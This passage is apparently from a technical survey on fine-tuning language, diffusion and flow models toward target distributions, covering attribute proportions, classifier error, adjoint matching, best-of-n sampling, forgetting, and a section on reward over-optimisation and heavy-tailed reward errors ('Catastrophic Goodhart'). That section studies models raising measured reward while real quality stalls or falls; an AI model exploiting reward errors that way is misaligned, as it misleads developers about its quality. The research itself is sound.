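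Jiang and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to mode-seeking. The DPO objective supports this explanation for uneven targets. If 79% of preferred answers are male and every rejected answer has the opposite gender, fully optimizing the objective at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a male answer by more than 500,000. But with an even target, each gender wins half of the comparisons, so the optimal model would keep its starting proportions. The collapse on even targets must therefore come from the training process rather than the objective.

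Most of these tests asked for the attribute directly. When the models instead wrote stories about a day in a worker's life, no method controlled gender well. With 50-50 targets in the United States, the 7-billion-parameter model's error was 0.38 both before and after training, equivalent to an 88-to-12 split in each occupation. Sentiment was easier to control, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's error fell from 0.30 to 0.13. Jiang and colleagues suggest that associations between gender and occupation become harder to override in longer texts.

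### Who chooses the proportions

None of these methods can determine what the proportions should be. About 4% of construction and extraction workers in the United States are women, so a story generator that follows the statistics would make the worker a man in about 96 of every 100 stories about these jobs. Jiang and colleagues argue that real proportions are useful where accurate statistics matter, as in medicine, but that in other settings they can reinforce existing inequalities. They leave the proportions to be decided separately for each application.

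Equal shares also involve a choice, because they depend on the list of categories. With the five racial categories in these experiments, one fifth of the workers would be Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islanders, far above their share of the population. The gender experiments use only two categories, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Leaving the model alone isn't neutral either, since a model without fine-tuning made only 8% of software developers women, compared with 21% in the United States.

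The methods also differ in who chooses the proportions. With MaD-RL or steering tokens, the developer fixes them during training. With a model trained to sample from stated distributions, each user can choose the proportions, including skewed ones. With EBFT, whoever collected the reference texts has set them, perhaps without noticing.

### When the classifier is wrong

Training can only match the proportions that the classifier reports. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of biographies of women and mistakes 5% of biographies of men for biographies of women. If the true share of women is m, the reported share is

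0.8m + 0.05(1 − m) = 0.05 + 0.75m

Training the reported share to 50% would make the true share 60%. The problem is worse for small targets because the reported share is 5% even when the model writes about no women. Training toward a target of 4% would therefore push the true share toward zero.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them by asking for a reported share of 8%, which corresponds to a true share of 4%. But the error rates can change during training. Kulkarni and colleagues treat the classifier as fixed and correct, and their reward is the same for every response with the same label. If the classifier can label a mostly English solution as Hindi, and the model is more accurate in English, the correctness reward will favour that solution over one that is really in Hindi. The reported proportions could then match the target exactly while the model writes less and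 less Hindi. People would need to check samples from each category throughout training, because error rates measured on the base model's texts may no longer apply.

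## Fine-tuning diffusion and flow models toward a reward-weighted distribution

Nearly every method described so far uses π(y), the probability of a finished output. Diffusion and flow models, the dominant models for images and video, can't easily compute it.

### From noise to a finished image

A flow model starts from random noise, x₀, and turns it into a finished output, x₁, over many small steps. For each state x and each time t between 0 and 1, a network v gives a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the state should move. A step of length h is

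x(t+h) = x(t) + h v(x(t), t)

Developers train the network by mixing real images with noise in varying proportions and fitting v to the direction from the noise to the image. Diffusion models usually learn to predict the noise instead, which carries the same information.

The sampler above is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the image. A sampler can also add fresh noise at every step, with strength σ(t), if it adjusts the velocity to compensate. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) gives a single formula for flow and diffusion samplers. With a perfect network and very small steps, every choice of σ(t) gives the same distribution of images.

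Many sampling paths can lead to the same image, and its probability is a sum over all of them, so policy-gradient methods need a substitute for its log-probability, log π(x₁). *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two. The first treats each sampling step as an action, whose probability is easy to compute because the added noise is normally distributed. The second uses the ordinary training loss on the generated image, which gives a lower bound on its log-probability. Papers that use the second substitute report training up to about 50 times faster.

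### Penalising the whole path

The KL divergence between finished images also depends on probabilities that nobody can compute, but the KL divergence between whole sampling paths is easy. Let b be the base model's corrected velocity, and suppose that tuning adds a control u:

Base: x(t+h) = x(t) + h b(x(t), t) + √h σ(t) ε

Tuned: x(t+h) = x(t) + h b(x(t), t) + h σ(t) u(x(t), t) + √h σ(t) ε

Here ε is fresh standard normal noise. From the same state, both steps have variance hσ², and their means are hσu apart. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is h‖u‖²/2. Adding up the steps gives

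KL(tuned paths‖base paths) = average of ½ ∫ ‖u‖² dt

This is an upper bound on the KL divergence between finished outputs. Every path has one endpoint, so the divergence splits into two parts:

KL of paths = KL of finished outputs + average KL of the paths to each output

The last term can't be negative. It is positive whenever the tuned model reaches the same images by different paths, so a path penalty can discourage changes that don't affect the images.

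Many implementations penalise the unweighted squared difference between the old and new velocities. Passaro and colleagues point out that this penalty equals the path KL only if the squared differences are weighted correctly over time. For the noise schedule that adjoint matching uses, the weight is t/(1 − t), so a squared difference at t = 0.9 should count 81 times as much as one at t = 0.1.

### The bias from the starting noise

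Fine-tuning is now a control problem like those of Todorov and Kappen: choose u to maximise the average of

r(x₁)/β − ½ ∫ ‖u‖² dt

A KL penalty leads to a tilted distribution, as before, but here the tilting happens separately for each starting noise:

p\*(x₁ | x₀) = a(x₁ | x₀) exp(r(x₁)/β) / Z(x₀)

The control can change how a sample evolves from its starting noise x₀, but not how often each x₀ occurs. Suppose x₀ decides whether an image shows a cat or a dog, with equal chances, and cats earn a reward of 1 while dogs earn 0. At β = 0.5, the tilted distribution contains 88% cats. The controlled sampler still produces 50%, however low β is, because every image it can reach from a given x₀ has the same reward.

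A one-dimensional example shows the size of the bias. Let the base model's outputs follow a standard normal distribution and let the reward be cx. Completing the square gives

exp(−x²/2) exp(cx/β) = exp(−(x − c/β)²/2) exp(c²/(2β²))

The tilted distribution is therefore normal with mean c/β and variance 1, and its KL divergence from the base model is c²/(2β²). Halving β doubles the shift in the mean and quadruples the KL divergence. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, in which the mean of a normal distribution with variance s² shifts by s²c/β. Tilting therefore moves outputs furthest in the directions where the base model varies most.

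With c = 1 and β = 0.5, the target has mean 2 and a KL divergence of 2. The table shows what the control problem produces instead at different noise strengths. The results are for training that mixes noise and data along a straight line, so the state at time t is (1 − t) times the noise plus t times the data.

| Noise strength σ | Correlation of x₀ and x₁ | Mean after tuning | KL of outputs | KL of paths |
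|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deterministic) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 1 throughout | 0.46 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 2 throughout | 0.04 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Memoryless | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If ρ is the correlation between the starting noise and the output, the tuned mean is (1 − ρ²)c/β. Tuning doesn't change a deterministic sampler at all, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note, because its starting noise determines its output.

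### Memoryless noise

The bias disappears if the finished output is independent of the starting noise, since Z(x₀) is then the same for every x₀. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. For straight-line mixing, the memoryless schedule is

σ(t) = √( 2(1 − t)/t )

The noise level σ(t) is infinite at the start, 1.41 halfway through and zero at the end. The early noise erases the influence of x₀, while the last steps refine the image with almost no added noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift σ(t) slightly in their code to avoid dividing by zero.

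Some other schedules with enough early noise are also memoryless, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only theirs lets a developer fine-tune with it and then sample with any other schedule. This matters because most people sample from flow models deterministically.

At the memoryless optimum, the path penalty also matches the change in the output distribution. For any given output, the tuned and base models have the same distribution over the paths that lead to it, so the extra term is zero and both KL divergences in the table equal 2.

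### Adjoint matching

The best control at an intermediate state depends on all the final samples that state could still lead to. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) defines the relevant quantity, the soft value, as the logarithm of the average of exp(r(x₁)/β) over the final samples the base model could generate from that state, and explains why it is hard to estimate. Finishing the image many times takes a lot of compute. Scoring a one-step guess at the finished image takes less compute but is biased, especially early on. If a noisy state could become a cat or a dog, the guess is a blend of the two, and its reward may be close to neither the cat's nor the dog's.

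Adjoint matching avoids learning the value and estimates its gradient instead. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw paths from the current model with memoryless noise.
2. At the end of each path, compute g, the gradient of r(x₁)/β, which is the direction in which changing the image raises the reward fastest.
3. Carry g back to earlier times with g(t−h) = g(t) + h g(t)∇b(x(t), t), where ∇b is the derivative of the base model's corrected velocity with respect to the state.
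4. Train the tuned velocity at each visited state toward the base velocity plus σ²g/2, using squared error with weight 4/σ².

Like trajectory balance, this is a squared-error loss, but it doesn't involve Z. It does need a reward that a computer can differentiate.

In the one-dimensional example, g(t) is (c/β) × t/(t² + (1−t)²) on every path. The regression target has no noise, so training is complete after one exact fit. The deterministic sampler then maps each starting noise x₀ to x₀ + c/β.

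The exact gradient of the control objective also includes derivatives of the tuned model's control. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that these terms average to zero at the optimum, so they drop them and call the result the lean adjoint. The update takes less computation and is potentially less noisy, and the optimal control is still the only stationary point of the average loss. Away from the optimum, however, the lean adjoint doesn't give the true gradient, as *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) also notes. That paper also writes the loss for arbitrary noise schedules. In the Gaussian example, weak noise would reintroduce the bias.

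Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image flow model with ImageReward, a model of human preferences, as the reward. They compared methods at roughly equal training time. They measured how well images matched their text with ClipScore, preference with HPSv2 (a reward model not used in training), and diversity with DreamSim, a perceptual distance between images. DRaFT-1 follows the reward's gradient through only the last sampling step and has no explicit target distribution. The table gives results for deterministic sampling.

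| Training | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Full continuous adjoint | 29.49 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint matching, β = 0.001 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint matching, β = 0.00008 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

At the smaller β, adjoint matching scores about the same as DRaFT-1 on preference while keeping much more diversity. But the models probably stopped well short of their target distributions. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.01 in ImageReward between two images already multiplies their relative odds under the target by 22,000, yet making β 12.5 times smaller changed the results only moderately. Training length, as well as β, probably limited how far the models moved.

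The memoryless sampler also worked less well in practice than in theory. The base model's ClipScore was 24.15 with memoryless noise and 28.32 with the deterministic sampler, so training used noticeably worse images than people would see afterwards.

### Many small tilts

Some rewards have no usable gradient, for example when they come from an outside program. Pachebat and colleagues divide the tilt exp(r/β) into N small tilts, exp(r/(Nβ)). For a small tilt, the change to the diffusion model's prediction is approximately 1/(Nβ) times the covariance between the reward and the direction from the noisy state toward the clean output. Estimating this covariance requires only reward scores. In each round, the model generates samples and learns the small change, and the updated model starts the next round.

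The method was tested on a two-dimensional mixture of two normal distributions, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), each with variance 0.5. The reward was four times the second coordinate, so the exact target is the same mixture with its centres moved to (−2, 2) and (2, 2).

Pachebat and colleagues say that the method recovers this target, but their reported results don't show it. With 20 to 200 tilts, the negative log-likelihood was between 6.3 and 7.2, and the squared error of the mean was between 1.6 and 2.2. A model that stayed at the base distribution would score about 6.8 and, if the error is averaged over the two coordinates, 2.0. A perfectly tuned model would get the same scores if someone compared it with the base distribution by mistake, so the results could also reflect an evaluation error. Neither measure improved steadily with more tilts, although using more should shrink the approximation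 error.

### The worst and best outputs

Some developers care less about the average reward than about extremes. An image service may want fewer terrible images, while a chemist may need one outstanding molecule. Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, replace the average reward with the average over the worst or best share q of outputs, a measure known as conditional value at risk. With a suitable threshold T, the optimal distributions are

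Worst outputs: a(x) exp( −max(T − r(x), 0)/(βq) ) / Z

Best outputs: a(x) exp( max(r(x) − T, 0)/(βq) ) / Z

Both are ordinary tilted distributions with a modified reward. Tail-aware flow fine-tuning (TFFT) first finds T by a one-dimensional search over base-model samples, then runs adjoint matching once. An earlier method, Flow Density Control, had to repeat the fine-tuning several times.

The Gaussian example shows how different these targets are, with c = 1, β = 0.5 and q = 20%:

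| Objective | Average reward | Worst 20% | Best 20% | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all outputs | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Average of the best 20% | 2.0 | −1.3 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

The last target leaves 80% of outputs near the base distribution and moves the other 20% to around 10. Its threshold is about 5.1. Base-model samples exceed that about once in seven million draws, so a search over them would almost never find one above the threshold. The theory of Wang and colleagues assumes bounded rewards, so it doesn't cover this exact case. A reward model that wrongly gives high scores to some rare outputs could still cause a similar problem.

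In their image experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward for 82 GPU-hours per method. Average reward was almost the same for adjoint matching (0.852) and TFFT (0.850). The average over the worst 20% was higher for TFFT (−0.306) than for adjoint matching (−0.370), as expected, but each figure has an uncertainty of more than 0.03. TFFT also reduced diversity slightly more, from 0.350 in the base model to 0.289, compared with 0.306 for adjoint matching.

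For molecules, the reward was chemical stability and the objective was the average reward of the best 10%. TFFT raised this average to 183.4, compared with 167.1 for adjoint matching and 161.5 for the base model, with uncertainties of 7 to 16. The best molecule scored 5,059. One such molecule in a run of 2,000 would add about 30 to that run's top-10% average, so a few outliers could explain the gap. The effect on validity is clearer. TFFT kept 85.7% of molecules chemically valid, compared with 78.3% for adjoint matching and 87.4% before tuning.

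### Regularising the finished images

Passaro and colleagues propose distributional functional rewards (DFR) to control the distribution of images directly. They keep the velocity penalty, which stabilises training, and add a second penalty, λR(π), that measures how the finished images differ from the base model's. As with the required proportions in the previous section, the derivative of this penalty gives each image an extra reward that changes with the model.

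Their main version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares distances between images. An image's extra reward is

average distance to the model's other images − average distance to the base model's images

The first term encourages variety, and the second term keeps images close to the base model's. A second version (FD) matches the mean and covariance of image features. A third (DS) rewards only DreamSim distance between generated images and does nothing to keep them close to the base model's.

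The optimum is still a tilted distribution, but its reward depends on the distribution itself. Squared distance makes the Gaussian example easy to calculate, although the method excludes it because it would measure only a change in the mean. If the tuned mean is m, the extra reward lowers the reward's slope from c to c − 2λm. Then m = (c − 2λm)/β, so m = c/(β + 2λ). With λ = 0.25, the mean falls from 2 to 1.

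Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions. They compared DFR with RAM, the method DFR builds on, which has only the velocity penalty. For a fair comparison, they evaluated each model when it first reached a given reward. The table shows results at a GenEval score of 0.96, up from 0.63 before tuning. Drift is the distance between the feature distributions of images from the tuned and base models.

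| Training | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.302 |
| RAM | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| DFR, MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| DFR, FD | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| DFR, DS | 114.5 | 0.225 |

The third version has the most diversity and the smallest reduction in drift, as expected from its reward. DFR's images had scores comparable to RAM's on two preference models, ImageReward and PickScore, so the extra diversity doesn't seem to come from worse images. The additional penalty made each training step 3% to 9% slower.

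Raising RAM's velocity penalty couldn't produce the same result, because RAM then no longer reached 0.96 in every run. On a second task, writing legible text in images, RAM's best diversity at a reward of 0.96 was 0.192, while the three DFR versions reached 0.197 to 0.224. Every tuned model still lost diversity, and the best GenEval diversity in the table is about a quarter below the base model's.

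### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, give up the tilted distribution as the target. Their Wasserstein-tilted flow maps use no noise during sampling and penalise the change in velocity itself:

average of r(x₁)/β − ½ ∫ ‖u‖² dt, where the velocity is v + u

The control is no longer multiplied by σ, so it can steer a deterministic sampler, where σ = 0. The sampler maps each starting noise to the endpoint that best balances reward against the steering penalty. This dependence on the starting noise is now part of the method rather than a bias.

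With a linear reward and a standard normal base, this also produces a shifted normal distribution. For straight-line mixing, the shift is (π/2)c/β, or 3.14 in the example, compared with 2 under tilting. The same β allows a larger shift here because the penalty for moving every output by a distance d is d²/π, compared with d²/2 for KL divergence.

Mammadov and colleagues compared transport with tilting in one dimension, placing a bell-shaped reward at various distances from a standard normal base. Transport achieved more reward, especially when the peak was far from the base. They used the same reward scale for both methods, so part of transport's advantage may come from a weaker penalty.

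Tilting and transport differ more fundamentally when the reward is pass-or-fail. Suppose an output passes if it is above 1, which 16% of base outputs are. At β = 0.5, tilting raises the pass rate to 58% and leaves the passing outputs in their original proportions. Transport raises it to 93%, but 78% of all outputs land exactly on the boundary, because moving them further would increase the penalty without increasing the reward. The theory of Mammadov and colleagues requires smoother rewards, though a steep smooth reward would have a similar effect. If the test is imperfect, it is worrying that most outputs at the optimum barely pass.

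Flow maps are attractive in practice because they are fast: a flow map is a network that jumps from any time to any later time in one evaluation. From a state at time t, the method jumps to a random later time, measures the steering cost there, and jumps to the finished image to get its reward. The cost and reward together give an estimate of the state's value. The method then trains the velocity toward the base velocity plus the gradient of this estimate. A second loss keeps the jumps consistent with the new velocity.

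Mammadov and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image flow map on HPSv2, giving every method about 48 GPU-hours. ImageReward wasn't part of training.

| Training | Network evaluations per image | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.274 | 0.997 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 1.210 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint matching | 50 | 0.357 | 1.380 | 0.210 |
| Wasserstein-tilted | 50 | 0.398 | 1.416 | 0.217 |
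| Wasserstein-tilted | 4 | 0.401 | 1.383 | 0.250 |

The method matched the best reward of adjoint matching with 47 times less computation, and the best reward of Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, with 280 times less. These figures exclude the computation needed to produce the flow map. The large experiments also replaced the exact reward gradient with a simpler one that improved both reward and diversity, so they don't directly test the optimum that the theory describes.

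Results on ImageNet were less one-sided. With one evaluation per image, the Wasserstein-tilted model scored 0.319 on HPSv2, the training reward, against 0.307 for VFM, another method based on flow maps. Both had a diversity score of 0.482. But on ImageReward, a different measure of preference, VFM scored 0.860 and the Wasserstein-tilted model 0.612.

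## What steering costs in fidelity to the base model

The image models in the last section scored higher after tuning but lost diversity and drifted from their base models. The same tradeoff occurs in language models, where KL(π‖a) is the usual measure of what is lost. Filtering and tilting minimize this divergence for a given validity or average reward, but that only helps if models with a small KL divergence keep most of the base model's abilities.

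### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling raises the reward without changing the model's parameters. It draws n responses from the base model, scores them and returns the best one. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, the developer only has to update the reward model.

The procedure has a definite output distribution. Let u(y) be the share of base-model responses that score no higher than y. The best of n responses scores no higher than y only if all n do, which has probability u(y)ⁿ. If ties are rare, this gives

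π(y) ≈ n u(y)ⁿ⁻¹ a(y)

For responses from the base model, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Among the selected responses, log u averages −1/n. The KL divergence therefore depends only on n:

KL(π‖a) = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. By the same reasoning, the selected response beats a random base-model response with probability n/(n + 1). In the other direction, KL(a‖π) is n − 1 − log n, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an upper bound.

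Many papers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the n samples rarely include the same response twice, but it can be far too high when repeats are common. In the four-answer example, where the base model is right half the time, a pass-or-fail reward keeps the divergence below log 2 (about 0.69), however large n becomes. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above the true value even when n was about 20.

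With a pass-or-fail reward and random choice among ties, best-of-n is exactly a tilted distribution, because responses keep their original proportions within the passing group and within the failing group. In the four-answer example, drawing three responses gives a validity of 0.875, almost the same as tilting with β = 0.5.

The table compares best-of-n with two alternatives at the same KL(π‖a), assuming ties are rare. One tilts the base model by each response's rank u, which gives the highest possible win rate. The other keeps sampling until a response scores above a threshold.

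| n | KL(π‖a) | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, best possible | Win rate, threshold | KL(a‖π) for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 58.8% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% | 1.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 92.0% | 12.2 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 58.8 |

Best-of-n therefore achieves close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence, but it is less computationally efficient than the threshold method. The threshold method reaches a 94.1% win rate at a KL divergence of 2.14, using 8.5 draws on average where best-of-n uses 16. Beirami and colleagues draw the same contrast between the two methods.

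The last column shows how much the measured loss of fidelity depends on the direction of the divergence. Best-of-16 returns a response from the worse half of the base model's distribution once in 65,536 attempts, while the base model does so half the time. KL(π‖a) gives these responses almost no weight, which is fine if the reward ranks them correctly.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Generating 16 responses for every one shown to a user is expensive, so developers also train models to produce the best-of-n distribution in one attempt. From the formula above,

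log( π(y)/a(y) ) = log n + (n − 1) log u(y)

The best-of-n distribution is a tilted distribution with β = 1 and a reward of (n − 1) log u(y). A developer can estimate u(y) by counting the base-model samples that y beats, then apply any of the earlier training methods. The simplest is supervised training on the winning responses, which minimises forward KL to the best-of-n distribution.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence from the base model, then trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling. In theory, best-of-n with n = 8 has a win rate of 88.9% and a KL divergence of 1.20. In tests on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues with n = 8, the trained model had a high win rate and changed response length relatively little, while other methods had to change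 length more to reach a comparable win rate.

Best-of-n depends only on how the reward ranks responses, so doubling every reward has no effect, whereas it would change the result under a KL penalty. Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. If the base model produces some harmful text once in a million samples, best-of-16 produces it at most 16 times in a million, however high its reward.

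### When the reward is imperfect

These win rates use the same reward that selects the responses. Over-optimisation happens when a model's reward keeps rising while the quality the reward was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard description in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a language model against a smaller one, its score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of KL(π‖a), they fitted the stand-in's score with two curves:

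Best-of-n: A d − B d²

Reinforcement learning: A d − B d log d

A measures the initial gain and B measures how quickly errors erode it, and both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/(2B). If A were four times B, the peak would be at a KL divergence of 4, or n of about 150. These researchers computed the KL divergence of best-of-n from the formula, so its true tradeoff between KL divergence and reward is at least as good as the published curves show, as Beirami and colleagues note.

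True quality can keep rising even when the reward is imperfect. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with variance 1. Tilting then raises average quality and average error by 1/β each, so the measured gain is twice the real one, but quality still improves as β shrinks. The fall in quality in the fitted curves therefore requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become less like the reward model's training data.

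### Heavy-tailed errors

How much a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward depends on how common very large errors are. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. For example, suppose the share of base-model responses with an error above t is 1/t³. A model that copies the base model, except that with a small probability of 10/t it gives a response whose error exceeds t, adds at least 10 to the average error.

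| Error threshold t | Base model's probability | Tuned model's probability | KL(π‖a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 |

The measured reward rises by about 10 in every row, while the KL divergence approaches zero. In the last row, 99.99% of responses are the same as before, so real quality has hardly changed. If the probability of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain would require a KL divergence of nearly 10 at large t.

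Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some models get arbitrarily high reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model but are no better than it. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty improves the optimal model. Their measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails, so those models may not have had this problem.

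In the heavy-tailed example, the tilted distribution doesn't exist at any β because Z is infinite. Real systems avoid this because texts have a maximum length and rewards have a maximum value, but a high maximum reward can cause nearly the same problem. Suppose a text has a base probability of one in a million and its reward exceeds every other text's by R. At β = 0.5, its share of the tilted distribution is 2% if R is 5 and 98.5% if R is 9. A penalty that seems safe can therefore fail suddenly when training finds a text whose reward is inflated by slightly more.

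The chi-squared divergence used in χPO is about ten million for the last row of the table, so penalising it would rule out that model. Best-of-n also prevents such a takeover, because it multiplies any output's probability by at most n. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, the sample selected at large n usually has a large error rather than high quality, so the extra samples improve quality little.

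### Over-optimisation with a correct verifier

Training can generalise badly even when the reward is correct. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with DAPO, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked and then declined.

Further training runs started from the best checkpoint, each with a different KL penalty. The penalty was on distance from that checkpoint, because penalising distance from the original base model quickly lowered accuracy. Penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A strength of 1 prevented both the decline and any improvement.

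Huang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the tuned model and the checkpoint in both directions after 100 steps. Stronger penalties shrank the reverse KL, from the tuned model to the checkpoint, much faster than the forward KL. The two directions are nearly equal when every probability has changed only slightly, so a large gap means that some of the checkpoint's responses have become much rarer in the tuned model.

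Their explanation is that reverse KL is mode-seeking. The main runs complicate this because they put the k₃ estimator in the loss, where its per-token gradient is that of a forward-KL penalty. A different estimator gave the same pattern in accuracy. A more important factor may be that both penalties use only texts from the tuned model, so once the model stops writing a solution, neither penalty can restore it.

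The ARMOR method fits this explanation. It adds one correct solution from the checkpoint to every group of responses, and this alone stopped the collapse. A second change raised the peak accuracy. DAPO normally limits how far one update can change a token's probability relative to the old model. ARMOR applies the limit to a mixture of the tuned model and the checkpoint, which allows larger changes for tokens that are more likely under the checkpoint. For example, if the old model gives a token a probability of 0.01, the checkpoint gives it 0.5, and the limit is a 20% increase, mixing in 10% of the checkpoint raises the token's maximum probability after one update from 0.012 to 0.023.

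ARMOR raised average accuracy on three competition benchmarks from 40.6% to 45.8% for this model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B. Pass@16 rose by less than two points in both cases, so most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably rather than solving more of them. Huang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their scores on AIME 2024, one of the three benchmarks, so the results probably look slightly better than they are. Accuracy was highest when they periodically replaced the checkpoint with a newer one. This keeps the model close to a recent version but doesn't limit its total distance from the base model.

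### What models forget

Fine-tuning on one task can damage unrelated abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised training or GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models lost much less performance on these benchmarks than the supervised models.

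They propose that forgetting depends on KL(a‖π), measured on prompts from the new task. If so, a developer could estimate the damage without testing every old ability. The strongest evidence comes from a small image classifier that first learned to recognise digits and clothing. It was then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones, with any digit of the right parity counting as correct. KL(a‖π) explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, compared with 93% for KL(π‖a), 80% for total variation and at most 58% for changes in the network's parameters. In the language-model experiments, KL(a‖π) explained 71%.

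In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which fully correct labels were closest to the base model. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the target mattered more than the algorithm.

They also give a theorem that policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful model closest in KL to its starting point. They model training as a series of exact projections, but ordinary gradient ascent can end up elsewhere. In the four-answer example, it moved toward the single most common correct answer instead of the filtered distribution. Reinforcement learning may often stay close to the base model, but it doesn't always find the closest fully successful model.

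*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning, but a weaker link to KL. The table gives its results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points, and a negative loss means that other abilities improved. The supervised training data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
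|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The model's win rate on a conversation benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised training on the arithmetic puzzles, but was 42.0% after GRPO.

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own current responses provides most of the protection against forgetting. Supervised training provided much of the same protection when the model generated new training responses at the start of each pass through the data.

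Across the experiments with two small models, the correlation between KL(a‖π) and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one supervised run had a KL divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks, while a GRPO run on a different task had a divergence of 34.9 and lost less than one point. Comparing different tasks is somewhat unfair because longer responses usually have larger divergences, but a larger divergence also came with less forgetting within a single task. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general knowledge, using its own filtered responses led to a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points, while using responses from the larger model led to a divergence of 48.4 and a loss of 28.9 points.

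The run on filtered responses moved the model much further from the base model than its target required. It trained on the base model's own correct answers, so its target was the filtered distribution, the closest one that is always correct. A model that only reduced its error rate from 50% to 1%, and otherwise kept its original proportions, would have a KL(a‖π) of about 1.6, but the measured value was 39.3. Chen and colleagues used at most five responses per prompt and a fairly high learning rate. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting but also left the model less accurate on the new task.

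One explanation for the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. If the model has a single bell curve to move, reverse KL forgets more than forward KL. If it has two, reverse KL can move one and leave the other nearly untouched, while forward KL loses 12% of the overlap with old knowledge. But the forward-KL runs used data only from the new task. The simulation therefore shows the risk of leaving old knowledge out of the training data, and is not evidence against forward KL to a target that includes that knowledge.

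### What a small average can hide

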